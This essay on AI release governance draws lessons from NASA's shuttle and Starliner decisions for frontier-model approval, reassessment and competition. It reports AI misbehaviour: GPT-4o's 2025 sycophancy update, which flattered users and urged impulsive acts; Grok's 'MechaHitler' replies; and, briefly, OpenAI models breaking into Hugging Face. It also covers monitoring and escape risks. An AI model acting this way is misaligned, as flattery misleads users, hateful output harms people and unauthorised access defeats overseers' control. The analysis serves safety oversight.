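People at NASA agreed much more about what could destroy a shuttle than AI experts do about how dangerous models are. The night before Challenger launched, both sides of the debate over whether to proceed knew that hot gas escaping through a booster joint could be fatal, but they disagreed about whether cold made this more likely. NASA's agreement wasn't complete, since some engineers doubted that foam could break Columbia's wing until a test proved it. But when a dispute is about a known part, people can inspect, redesign or protect that part.

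Experts disagree more about some AI hazards than others. They broadly understand how a model could help someone write malicious software, and they can compare their estimates with actual losses from cybercrime. Saeri and colleagues found more disagreement about misaligned AI, dangerous capabilities and the concentration of power, which have no historical record on which to base an estimate. An AI developer is therefore in much the same position as NASA when judging the risk of computer attacks, but in a worse one when judging the risk that a model might deceive or escape its overseers.

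### Nothing to waive without a requirement

NASA could make decisions despite such wide disagreement partly because it had written requirements. A rule that a joint must have a working backup seal does not depend on anyone's estimate of the odds of failure. An engineer only has to show that the backup may not work, and a manager who wants to fly anyway must ask for a waiver. A technical authority needs a technical baseline because, without one, there is no requirement to waive, and the objector and the manager have only their differing opinions about the risk.

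A baseline does not guarantee a good decision. NASA concluded in 1982 that it could not rely on the second seal in the booster joint, and waived the requirement for a backup the following year. In 1985 Lawrence Mulloy, the booster manager, placed a formal constraint on launches because of seal damage, then waived the constraint for six flights in a row before the launch in which Challenger's crew died. Still, each waiver was a recorded choice to depart from a known standard, and a stronger safety office could have challenged it.

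AI developers have few comparable requirements. According to the essay on Apollo, the EU's AI Act legally requires evaluation without specifying what that means technically, and the US standards agency NIST does not prescribe how much evaluation is enough. Developers' own policies fill some of the gap, but unreliably. Anthropic, according to the essay, committed in 2023 to defining its fourth safety level before training models at the third. It reached the third level in May 2025 and had still not defined the fourth in April 2026.

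There are several possible authors for a shared baseline:

- **Developers** know their models best, but they have an interest in writing requirements that their next model will meet.
- **Governments and standards bodies** have the authority to bind every company, but they may take longer to agree a test than developers take to make it obsolete.
- **Outside evaluators** such as METR and the UK's AI Security Institute have the skill and can revise a test quickly, but nobody has given them the power to impose one.

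The most workable arrangement is probably for evaluators to draft the tests, a public body to adopt them, and the developer's safety officials to apply them. This fits the views of the experts in Saeri and colleagues' study, who gave developers and governance bodies the most responsibility for addressing AI risks. The evaluators could start with hazards whose mechanisms are well understood. People whose estimates of the probability of human extinction differ by a factor of 170 could still agree that a model should not be sold to the public if testers need only an afternoon to make it help with a biological weapon.

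### What developers call acceptable

A requirement also needs a limit on acceptable risk. OpenAI defines the harms covered by its *Frontier Governance Framework* quite precisely, including any single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage, but it is much vaguer about likelihood. Before deployment, the remaining risk must fall within "acceptable levels", with "appropriate safety margins", and the company uses "holistic judgment" to decide whether a model has crossed a danger threshold.

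Two careful executives could read those words very differently without breaking the policy. One might accept a 1 in 1,000 chance of such an incident from each release, and the other only 1 in 100,000. If the company made 20 releases a year, the first executive would expect a disaster about every 50 years and the second about every 5,000.

Other developers are no more exact about the overall risk. Anthropic has described the risk of catastrophe from a model's own misbehaviour as "low" or "very low", and Google DeepMind requires a governance body to find a safety case adequate. xAI sets a limit of 1 harmful answer in 20, but this applies only to a model's responses in a test, and a single answer about a weapon could matter more than thousands about minor crimes. NASA, by contrast, set a limit of 1 in 270 on the estimated chance of losing the crew on flights that carry its crews to the space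 station. Such estimates may be poor, as the shuttle's was, but an engineer can at least object that a spacecraft does not meet the limit.

Two OpenAI rules would help someone who objects to a release when there is no numerical estimate of the risk. OpenAI has treated a model as having crossed a danger threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence, which puts the burden of proof on those who want to release. It must also document why it considers the risk acceptable and which foreseeable conditions might undermine that reasoning. A safety lead who saw one of those conditions arise would have a specific reason to reopen the decision.

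Neil Thompson of MIT, one of Saeri's co-authors, said that the nuclear power and aviation industries would not tolerate risks as high as those in their study, according to the University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026). Human spaceflight has been more lenient. NASA was still flying the shuttle at an estimated risk of 1 in 90, which it could justify partly because astronauts are volunteers who know the job is dangerous.

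### Nobody asks the public

NASA requires the people who will run a risk to accept it formally. This protects them only if they know what they are accepting, and Challenger's crew did not know about the argument over the seals the night before launch. People exposed to a dangerous AI model, whether or not they use it, have no such step. Experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues judged users and the wider public to be the most vulnerable to AI risks, and one expert wrote that affected people "lack both the agency and systemic leverage" to reduce those risks.

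Developers' staff cannot assume that the public shares their view of what risk is acceptable. O'Donovan and colleagues found that 9% of AI researchers thought the risks of AI outweighed the benefits, compared with 28% of the British public in a 2023 government survey. Yet in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the public put the chance of a major AI-driven harm event by 2050 at 35%, well below the experts' 62%. The surveys asked different groups different questions, but they suggest that people can expect less harm and still be less willing to accept the risk.

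Requiring every individual's consent would be unworkable, because one person's refusal could stop every release. Other industries have the same problem. People who live under a flight path, for example, do not individually consent to the risk. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* cites mandatory standards, enforcement, liability and a general expectation of low risk as the protections they have instead, and describes the equivalents for AI as "nascent or absent".

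A government could accept a risk for the public, roughly as NASA lets an official spokesperson accept one for others. The median expert in the institute's survey gave a 50% chance that the US, Britain or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, shortly after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, but both were already in use. A government's agreement would resemble an astronaut's only if it came before the release, from officials who had seen the objections. Even then, a government can consent only for its own people, and a model released in one country can help someone attack another.

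## Safety decisions for models that change after release

A company's head of safety or a government can approve a model only as it was at the review. By then the developer's staff have probably been using it, and the developer may soon change it.

### A release in stages

Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview first to its staff and then to selected organisations. Only a later model in its class reached the public. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, divides the company's precautions into similar stages. OpenAI confines models to isolated test environments during research, tests their alignment and monitors them closely when staff start using them, and adds protection against misuse at scale when outsiders get access.

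After releasing a model, a developer can retrain it, adjust its safeguards, admit new users, connect it to new tools or rewrite its system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation). Retraining is slow and produces an obvious new version, but an engineer can rewrite the system prompt in minutes, and a reviewer who looks only for new models would miss the change.

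### OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o

By April 2025, about 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. In about a year, OpenAI had made five major updates to the personality and helpfulness of GPT-4o, one of ChatGPT's models. For each update, engineers tested many small changes separately, combined them into one model and evaluated that model before launch.

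OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the April update made the model sycophantic, meaning that it told people what they wanted to hear. The model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. One change rewarded the model during training for the kind of answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up, and users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

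Before launch, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, although its staff had discussed the risk and its researchers were studying related problems.

OpenAI also had expert testers talk to each new model at length. None explicitly reported sycophancy, but some were more worried about a change in tone and style, and some said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed these impressions against the test results and users' reactions and decided to launch, which it later called "the wrong call".

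The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI's staff clearly saw the problem, and late that night they changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

A small user trial can show accurately whether most people like an update, but it is poor at detecting rare harm. Suppose an update leads one user in 10,000 to make a harmful decision. A trial with 5,000 users would have about a 61% chance of including nobody affected, but a release to 500 million users would affect about 50,000.

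OpenAI has not named the person who approved the launch. That person could have stopped it, while the testers could only advise. The Safety Advisory Group had no obvious reason to step in, because the Preparedness Framework covered only severe harm, such as thousands of deaths. OpenAI had revised the framework nine days before the rollout and removed persuasion from the dangers it tracked.

The programmer Willison (2025) thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was to trust automated tests and user trials over its testers. That mistake is easier to see in hindsight, since a company that held back every update somebody found slightly odd would release very few. The testers' feeling that something was odd probably wouldn't have met NASA's standard for a formal dissent. A short delay to find out what they had noticed would have been more useful, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the update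 was urgent.

OpenAI has since promised to require explicit approval of a model's behaviour for each launch, and to block launches over problems such as deception even when the only evidence is qualitative. It did not name an official who would give that approval.

### The Grok failure of July 2025

Grok, xAI's chatbot, replies to people who tag it in posts on the social network X. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July 2025, an update to related software gave Grok obsolete instructions in addition to its intended ones. The underlying language model did not change. The next day Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", sometimes unprompted, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). The update was live for 16 hours before xAI switched Grok off on X.

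xAI's staff traced the behaviour to a few lines by experimenting with the instructions. The lines told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, to reflect the tone and context of a post, and to reply like a human and keep things engaging. Someone reading them might have found them crude but not alarming. In a thread full of extremist posts, however, Grok followed them by producing more of the same. A developer therefore needs to test new instructions on realistic conversations, because reading them is not enough.

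xAI said it normally tested Grok's instructions along with the model before releasing changes. Its tests evidently did not catch this change, which came from code elsewhere in the system. Engineers could have stopped the update if they had noticed what it added. Once it was live, anyone with the authority to switch Grok off could have ended the episode. Staff saw the bad replies in the morning, but xAI did not disable Grok until shortly after 3 p.m., at least three hours later. It is not publicly known whether anyone asked for an earlier shutdown.

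xAI's control over Grok's instructions was already known to be weak. In May, the company had blamed an employee for bypassing its code review to change them. It was also rewriting them on purpose. On the day of the failure, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt* that new instructions told Grok to assume that media viewpoints were biased. Because the deliberate and accidental changes came so close together, users had little chance of working out which had caused what they saw.

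Fortune (2025) reported that xAI had released Grok 4, a frontier model, without the usual safety report. xAI said it had evaluated the model internally but gave no details. Without a published assessment, outsiders have nothing to compare later versions with.

### Which changes trigger a new assessment

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have rules on when a changed model needs to be reassessed. The latest version of Google DeepMind's rules is Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026). The table compares the main triggers for reassessment.

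| | Changes that call for an assessment | What the developer compares the model with | Rules for internal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Public release of a significantly more capable model. Other changes can wait for the next Risk Report | All models whose relevant risks it has publicly analysed | Publishes an analysis within 30 days of finding that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research |
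| OpenAI | Release of any frontier model outside the company, significant changes such as publishing weights or allowing customers to fine-tune, and updates that bring unexpectedly large gains in capability | The existing reports on capabilities and safeguards | Covers important internal agents that substantially extend what AI can do |
| Google DeepMind | First release of a frontier model outside the company, and later versions whose new abilities could undermine the case for accepting the risk | The last version that had a full assessment | A governance body must accept the remaining risk before high-risk internal use of models that reach certain levels |

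Most of these triggers depend on what a model can do. The GPT-4o update and the change to Grok's instructions made the models behave worse without making them noticeably more capable, so they would probably not have led to a full assessment under any of the three frameworks. This is understandable, because the companies wrote the frameworks for far more severe harm. But a similar software error could switch off the filter that stops a model from helping with biological weapons.

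OpenAI's rules come closest to covering changes after release. Its Preparedness Framework applies to significant changes in how it deploys a model if they mean an earlier report no longer reasonably applies. Under its Frontier Governance Framework, a serious incident may also be a reason to update the report on a model covered by EU law. Anthropic promises to keep its safeguards as described in its Risk Reports or to report noteworthy changes, generally in a later Risk Report. Readers might therefore not learn about a weakened safeguard until months later.

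Some exemptions save effort but rely on people noticing problems. OpenAI ordinarily requires no further safety measures for versions it fine-tunes or compresses from a model that has not reached its High level, unless there is reason to suspect a significant gain in capability. OpenAI also considers every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models, but it can skip the update if it plans to release a more capable model within a month. That release can be delayed repeatedly, as Starliner's launch was, while people keep using the older model.

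### Small changes that add up

Suppose a developer updates a model every week, and each update raises some measure of risk, such as the share of dangerous requests that get past the safeguards, by 2%. After 52 updates, the measure is 2.8 times its original value (1.02^52). If the developer reviews only updates that raise the measure by at least 20% over the previous version, it will review none of them.

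If the developer instead compares each version with the last one that had a full review, the tenth update triggers a new review, because 1.02^10 is about 1.22. The developer would then do about five full reviews a year. This comparison also works better with imprecise tests. A test accurate only to within 5% can't reliably detect a 2% change from one week to the next, but it can detect a 22% change since the last review.

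All three frameworks avoid comparing a model only with its immediate predecessor. Google's rule is the most explicit: after rounds of further training, the company checks how much the model has changed since the last version that had a full assessment. But the frameworks do not define words such as "material" and "significantly" numerically, so reviewers have as much latitude as they do with OpenAI's phrase "acceptable levels" of risk.

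Even with the right baseline, a measure can drift if reviewers keep approving increases. Five reviews that each accept a 22% rise would let the measure grow 2.7-fold in 50 weeks. NASA's managers came to accept foam strikes in much the same way. A developer therefore also needs a ceiling that stays the same after each review, such as a maximum share of dangerous requests that the model may answer.

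### What a developer can take back

A launch team cannot recall a rocket after liftoff, but a developer can withdraw a hosted model, one that runs on the developer's own servers. OpenAI restored the old GPT-4o in about a day. If someone discovers a flaw after a week, and attackers could otherwise have exploited it for two years, withdrawing the model cuts the time they have to exploit it by about 99%.

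Being able to withdraw a model after release is less of an advantage if the harm happens quickly or nobody notices it. An attacker with a week's access to a model like Claude Mythos Preview could find ways into many computer systems and use them after the developer had withdrawn the model. Withdrawal also depends on having a safe earlier version to restore, and it disrupts people who rely on the newer one.

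The ability to withdraw a model can justify releasing it on weaker evidence, but only for some dangers. OpenAI argues that real-world use helps it spot subtle problems, such as changes in tone. A limited public trial is a sensible way to look for those problems, but a very bad way to find out whether a model helps people make biological weapons.

Publishing a model's weights is much more like a launch, because anyone can copy them and the developer cannot recall the copies. Google warns that people who have the weights may be able to remove the safeguards. They can also retrain the model and give it better tools, so its abilities may grow after the developer has lost control of it. OpenAI therefore treats the results of any one round of capability tests as a minimum estimate of what a model can do. Its framework suggests that testers fine-tune a model if the company plans to publish the weights.

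Approval to host a model should not count as approval to publish its weights. Google's rules let it judge the security of a model's weights adequate if it decides that the benefits of publishing them outweigh the risks. Publication should require a separate concurrence from a technical authority, based on what a skilled attacker could do with the model over several years.

### NASA also keeps deciding

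The contrast between rockets and AI models that change after release is weaker than it looks, because NASA keeps making safety decisions after a vehicle's first launch. It holds a readiness review before every crewed flight, even if the vehicle has flown many times, and managers meet during the mission to consider new evidence. For example, while Starliner was docked at the space station, NASA decided to return it to Earth without its crew. During Columbia's final flight, NASA made the disastrous decision not to seek pictures of the shuttle's wing.

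A developer could treat each major version of a model as a new flight and monitoring after release as mission management. The number of reviews could be manageable. The shuttle flew 135 times in 30 years, about four and a half times a year, and OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in roughly its first year. Smaller changes are far more frequent, so automated tests would have to check most of them.

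After a flight ends, engineers can inspect the hardware before the next review, but a hosted model can run for years without such a break. A developer could create one by making each approval expire after, say, six months. Anthropic's regular Risk Reports and OpenAI's six-monthly check serve part of this purpose, but neither requires the company to withdraw a model if nobody renews its approval. With an expiry date, the people who want to keep the model running would have to justify doing so. Customers would need plenty of warning before a model was withdrawn, and the authority would need enough staff to avoid renewing every approval automatically.

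### A standing authority over changes

A technical authority that signs off a model only once has little control over what the public uses. It needs rules, written before any dispute arises, about which changes require its agreement. These rules should cover changes to instructions, tools and safeguards as well as retraining. Automated tests could check every change and let most proceed without delay. A change would wait for the authority's agreement if a test result was more than 20% worse than at the last full review or crossed the fixed ceiling.

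A few hundred test posts, some of them in extremist threads, would probably have exposed the problem with Grok within minutes. xAI ran similar simulations after the failure to check its fix. The GPT-4o update would have passed testing, because OpenAI had no test for sycophancy. When no test exists, the authority could let expert testers hold an update for a few days while they develop one for a problem they suspect. It would have to limit these holds, or testers could use them to block any update they disliked.

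#### Power to withdraw a model

An official on duty should be able to withdraw a model immediately and explain the decision afterwards. Returning it to service would need the authority's concurrence. In August 2026, OpenAI described a similar rule for some of its internal work. If its monitoring finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Under such a rule, xAI would probably have switched Grok off hours earlier.

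False alarms do much more harm when hundreds of millions of people use the product, and an official who can only shut everything down may hesitate too long. Milder measures would help, such as disabling one tool or changing the model's instructions, which OpenAI did on the Sunday night before it restored the old GPT-4o. The developer should also keep the last fully reviewed version ready to run.

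#### A say over internal use

The authority would also need a say before the company's own staff use a model. Google DeepMind's rule is the closest to NASA's concurrence, because a governance body must accept the risk before certain high-risk internal uses. Anthropic's 30-day rule requires a published analysis, which can come after staff have started using the model. Of OpenAI's High thresholds, only the cybersecurity one specifically requires safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* welcomed the framework's attention to misalignment inside the company, but objected that the framework did not specify how much assurance the safeguards must provide.

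After its models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI did more than its written rules required. It paused the use of frontier models in its research computing clusters for any run that could execute code or use tools with internet access, then decided case by case which work could resume. It also stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. The new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors. That is a large recurring expense, and a manager in a hurry would be tempted to cut it. An authority with its own monitoring budget could protect it better.

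OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. A technical authority could refuse to let a run continue until it had read and accepted that documentation. The UK's AI Security Institute also sees a need for earlier controls. In October 2026, its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* warned that risks were now emerging during development and that AI progress had outpaced several of the practices for managing them.

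Outsiders could check how the authority uses these powers. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that independent evaluators continuously assess how developers monitor their internal AI agents, what those agents have permission to do, and whether the models are aligned. The evaluators would publish detailed reports at least quarterly and have a clear way to escalate concerns. A quarterly report would come too late to stop a dangerous test, so someone at the company must be able to pause the work within minutes. But the report could reveal that managers had repeatedly restarted paused work without the authority's agreement.

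## Release decisions among commercial rivals

A technical authority can pause its own company's model but has no say over what a rival releases. If the rival goes ahead, the cautious company may lose customers, staff and investors, and the public may face much the same danger.

Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that in late September OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. In its leaked prospectus, Anthropic set out a path to more than $2 trillion and warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would delay its share offering until it could "make confident safety decisions". He may have expected public shareholders to make those decisions harder.

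### Marginal risk in numbers

Suppose any public release of a model at a certain level of ability brings a 2% chance of disaster, and a rival is 80% likely to release such a model whatever the first developer does. If the first developer releases its model, the chance of disaster is 2%. If it refuses, it gives up its lead and the chance falls to 80% of 2%, or 1.6%, a reduction of 0.4 percentage points.

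The case for refusing looks even weaker with more rivals. If four rivals each have an 80% chance of releasing and decide independently, the chance that all four hold back is only 0.16% (0.2^4). One developer's refusal then lowers the chance of disaster by about 0.003 percentage points. All five companies could do this calculation correctly, conclude that their own release hardly matters, and release, leaving the public with the full 2% chance of disaster.

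These figures assume that a second release adds no danger. That is reasonable if the danger is a criminal who needs help from only one model. It is a poor assumption if the danger is a model escaping its developer's control, because each company's model can do that separately. If each release brings an independent 2% risk, the total is about 3.6% when the first developer releases and 1.6% when it refuses. In that case, refusing removes almost 2 percentage points of risk, about five times as much as before. A safety lead who hears that a rival will release anyway should therefore ask which danger the speaker has in mind.

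The sums also assume that the rival ignores the refusal. The table returns to the case of one rival and a shared 2% risk.

| Rival's response to the refusal | Chance that the rival releases | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| It sees a gap in the market and hurries | 95% | 1.9% |
| It carries on as planned | 80% | 1.6% |
| It feels less pressure and takes time for more tests | 40% | 0.8% |
| It has to follow a rule that binds both companies | 5% | 0.1% |

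If refusing to release halves the chance that the rival releases, it removes 1.2 percentage points of risk, three times as much as when the rival carries on as planned. Even if the rival hurries, the public is slightly safer than if the first developer had released. A refusal would backfire only if it made the rival's model more dangerous, perhaps because the cautious company fell behind and could no longer do useful safety research. On these numbers, losing that research would have to raise the risk of the rival's release from 2% to 2.5% just to cancel the benefit of refusing. One skipped release is unlikely to do that, though a long series might.

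Nobody knows the probability that a rival will release, and the people who estimate it often want to release their own model. If a manager estimates it at 95% instead of 60%, the apparent benefit of refusing to release falls from 0.8 percentage points to 0.1.

A temporary refusal can also be useful. If a rival is three months behind, holding a model back gives defenders three months to repair their software. Anthropic's restriction of Claude Mythos Preview similarly gave defenders time to make repairs.

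### OpenAI's competitor clause

OpenAI added a version of the marginal-risk argument to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. If another developer releases a model at the High or Critical level without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own safeguard requirements. OpenAI reasons that such a release could raise the overall risk so much that its own safeguards would achieve less. It may lower requirements only for the type of risk involved, so a rival's weak biological safeguards would not justify weaker safeguards against cyberattacks. OpenAI must also announce the change, remain more protective than the rival, and share information to support that claim.

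Critics objected at once. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, quote Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, as saying that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, concluded that competitive pressure governs the company's decisions and that nothing it says about safety is fixed. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried more generally about companies changing their standards as their models approach particular dangers. Other experts praised the new framework for its clearer risk categories.

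Marcus's reading is too strong, because the conditions would restrain a company that took them seriously. But OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met them. Suppose it normally requires a model's safeguards to withstand 40 hours of expert attack, and a rival releases a model whose safeguards fail after six. OpenAI could respond to the release by cutting its requirement to ten hours and still be more protective than the rival. It would also have to judge that the cut did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, which is easy to conclude from the marginal-risk calculation.

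Rivals' models can affect OpenAI's ordinary reviews too. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the existing risk from other companies' models that have crossed the same threshold. OpenAI doesn't apply the clause's conditions to that comparison. The group could therefore accept weaker safeguards without OpenAI announcing that it had lowered its requirements.

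### Anthropic's replacement for its pause commitment

According to GovAI, Anthropic's promise to pause always had an exception. In 2023 the company could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version of the policy extended the exception to cases where any developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protections. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the pause commitment altogether.

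Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) argues that the risk to society depends on every developer. If one company paused while others went ahead without strong protections, it argues, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and responsible companies would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic writes that this has not yet happened but looks likely enough to prepare for.

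The old rule also discouraged Anthropic from declaring that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so would bring expensive protections or a pause. NASA's managers had a similar incentive not to declare a mishap on Starliner. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, adds in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that Anthropic could always revise its policy, although readers easily got the impression that the company was, in his words, "binding ourselves to the mast".

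GovAI's reviewers, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, were at first rather negative about the change. They argued that a pause would have been a credible signal of serious danger and might have pushed others to act, while a report that calls the risk unacceptable but justifies a release anyway would cause less alarm. They also feared that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises. They wrote that if the problem is collective, Anthropic should push harder for regulation.

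On balance they still preferred the new policy. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and thought it better to admit the constraint than to retain a promise the company would not keep. Anthropic had not lowered any protection already in place.

The change makes it much harder for staff who object to a release to win the argument. Under the old policy, a safety lead could point to a written promise to stop. Now the same person has to persuade executives that stopping is worthwhile whatever rivals do.

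Anthropic kept some promises about competitors, mostly for "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross its threshold for automating AI research:

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
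- If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will match or exceed their overall protection, and delay until it can.
- If one competitor has a significantly better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to catch up, but will not necessarily delay.

These promises don't cover perhaps the most likely case, a rival a few months behind with weaker safeguards. The first promise would not apply because Anthropic would have no clear lead, and the second does not apply if even one competitor is careless. Anthropic writes that it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but that leaves the decision to its executives. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the Risk Report if marginal risk plays a major role, so people who don't run the business day to day at least see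 the argument.

### What happened when Anthropic held back

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks a cautious company can lead others to follow its example, which he calls a "Race to the Top" in his November 2026 essay. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them, and writes that those companies then become much more interested in those practices. His evidence is his own experience as an employer. GovAI provides some independent support, counting 11 other companies that have adopted similar safety frameworks since Anthropic published the first. But publishing a framework costs a company far less than holding back a product.

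The essay also described how Anthropic had gone further than pausing general releases, postponing the first stage of training its latest model from November to January. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports Amodei's view that even a six-week delay is substantial, because American developers are usually only a few months apart and seldom lead Chinese models by more than six to 12 months. He said that no particular incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if it was not satisfied with its safety work by January.

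Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day. The rise counts against the idea that investors automatically punish caution, but it is weak evidence that they reward it, because the company had been listed for only 11 days and other news may have moved the price.

According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary, OpenAI says it also held back, pausing both training and evaluation of its most capable models for safety and security work and accepting a competitive disadvantage. With two close rivals both slowing down, a fixed 80% chance of release looks too pessimistic. Neither company necessarily influenced the other, since both had dealt with alarming behaviour by their models and with worried staff, and might have slowed down anyway.

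### NASA's deadlines and its two crew capsules

NASA has also worked under heavy schedule pressure. Before the loss of Columbia, managers were so intent on finishing the core of the space station by 19 February 2004 that staff received a screen saver counting down the seconds. In 2006 Michael Griffin cited the shuttle's approaching retirement when he overruled the objections to STS-121. NASA has had rivals as well, first the Soviet Union and now China, which plans to land astronauts on the Moon by 2030.

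NASA launches and frontier AI releases differ in who bears the risk. When NASA holds a launch, it removes all the risk of that launch to its astronauts, whatever other countries fly. No NASA manager can argue that the crew would probably face the same danger on someone else's rocket. Schedule pressure gave NASA a reason to accept more risk, but it never made a no-go decision seem pointless.

NASA has also created competition deliberately. In September 2014 it awarded contracts worth up to $4.2 billion to Boeing and $2.6 billion to SpaceX to carry crews to the space station, partly so that a fault in one capsule would not leave NASA without transport. In 2024 this allowed NASA to reject Starliner for the return trip and bring the crew home on Crew Dragon. But the Starliner investigators found that the wish for two providers had also led NASA to accept more risk before that flight. In 2019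 NASA's inspector general reported that the agency had agreed to pay Boeing $287 million above its fixed prices, partly to keep the company as a second provider.

Under a fixed-price contract, the company keeps any savings and pays for most overruns. An extra series of thruster tests, for example, might cost $30 million. NASA would have paid for it under its older contracts, which reimbursed a company's costs. Under a fixed price, the company pays and gains nothing directly if the tests find no fault. NASA's safety panel thought such contracts had weakened the agency's oversight of spacecraft still in development. SpaceX has flown crews under the same kind of contract since 2020, so a fixed price does not by itself make a vehicle unsafe. A fixed price is riskiest when the design is unfinished and the customer has too few engineers to notice what the company has left untested.

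An AI developer is in much the same position as Boeing, because it pays for its own tests and loses sales during any delay. But Boeing's customer, NASA, had its own engineers and could refuse to put a crew on the spacecraft. When Boeing maintained that Starliner could carry its crew home safely, NASA disagreed, and NASA's decision was final. A customer who distrusts an AI model can decline to buy it but can't stop the developer from selling it to everyone else.

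### Government access before release

A public authority could take the role NASA had in that dispute. The US government took a step in this direction on 5 May 2026, when its Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026) explains that the agreements let officials evaluate models before public release, sometimes with safeguards reduced or removed.

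An executive order followed on 2 June. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) describes a voluntary framework that includes classified tests and government access to a model for up to 30 days before release. The law firm thought the framework could become a foundation for more substantial federal oversight.

Taxpayers fund the government's testers, so the testers don't depend on the companies for their pay, but budget cuts could leave them short of staff, as at NASA. Under a voluntary scheme, the testers cannot stop a release. Someone who objects to a release gains at most a few weeks in which officials might find something alarming. A developer that takes part may also lose those weeks to a rival that does not, whereas if the wait were compulsory, neither would fall behind the other. The government can choose to use stronger powers,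 as it did ten days after the order, when it suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models.

Secrecy makes regulatory capture easier. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that only a select group of companies would know the details of how the government vets models. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia attended the White House meeting on the framework in August, and that smaller developers were unhappy about the secrecy. There are good reasons to hide test questions that would help an attacker, but it is harder to see why the public should not know what result counts as a failure or who can act on one.

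Political pressure could distort the testing in either direction. Basu writes that President Trump increasingly treats American dominance in AI as central to his legacy, so officials who found a danger would report it to someone with a strong interest in going ahead. NASA has a similar conflict when one official is responsible for both schedule and safety. Basu also describes Amodei as a "bogeyman" to Trump's supporters, and an administration could use a safety review to hold up a company it disliked. Published criteria and written reasons would make both abuses easier to detect.

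### Proposals for mandatory review

Amodei wants Congress to go further. His proposals include compulsory testing by government agencies or organisations they license, and a power to block the training or deployment of models that cross certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety. In its policy, Anthropic similarly favours having outside bodies decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether the arguments are good enough. This arrangement would be the closest equivalent to an industry-wide technical authority.

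Developers should probably pay for the reviews through a levy, with the agency choosing who tests each model. Testers hired by the companies would have a reason to be lenient, much as Morton Thiokol had a reason to please NASA. The levy need not be large. Twenty reviews a year at $10 million each would cost $200 million, about 0.25% of the $81 billion Anthropic raised when it listed its shares in November.

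Such a body could stop any company in its jurisdiction from releasing a model, which weakens the argument that a rival will go ahead anyway, but it could not stop foreign developers. If Chinese models are six to 12 months behind, as Amodei estimates, an American no-go might delay a dangerous ability by up to a year. That is enough time to repair a lot of software. A permanent no-go would need an international agreement. A review also helps only if developers can make a dangerous model safe enough to pass. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, criticizes Amodei for asserting without argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

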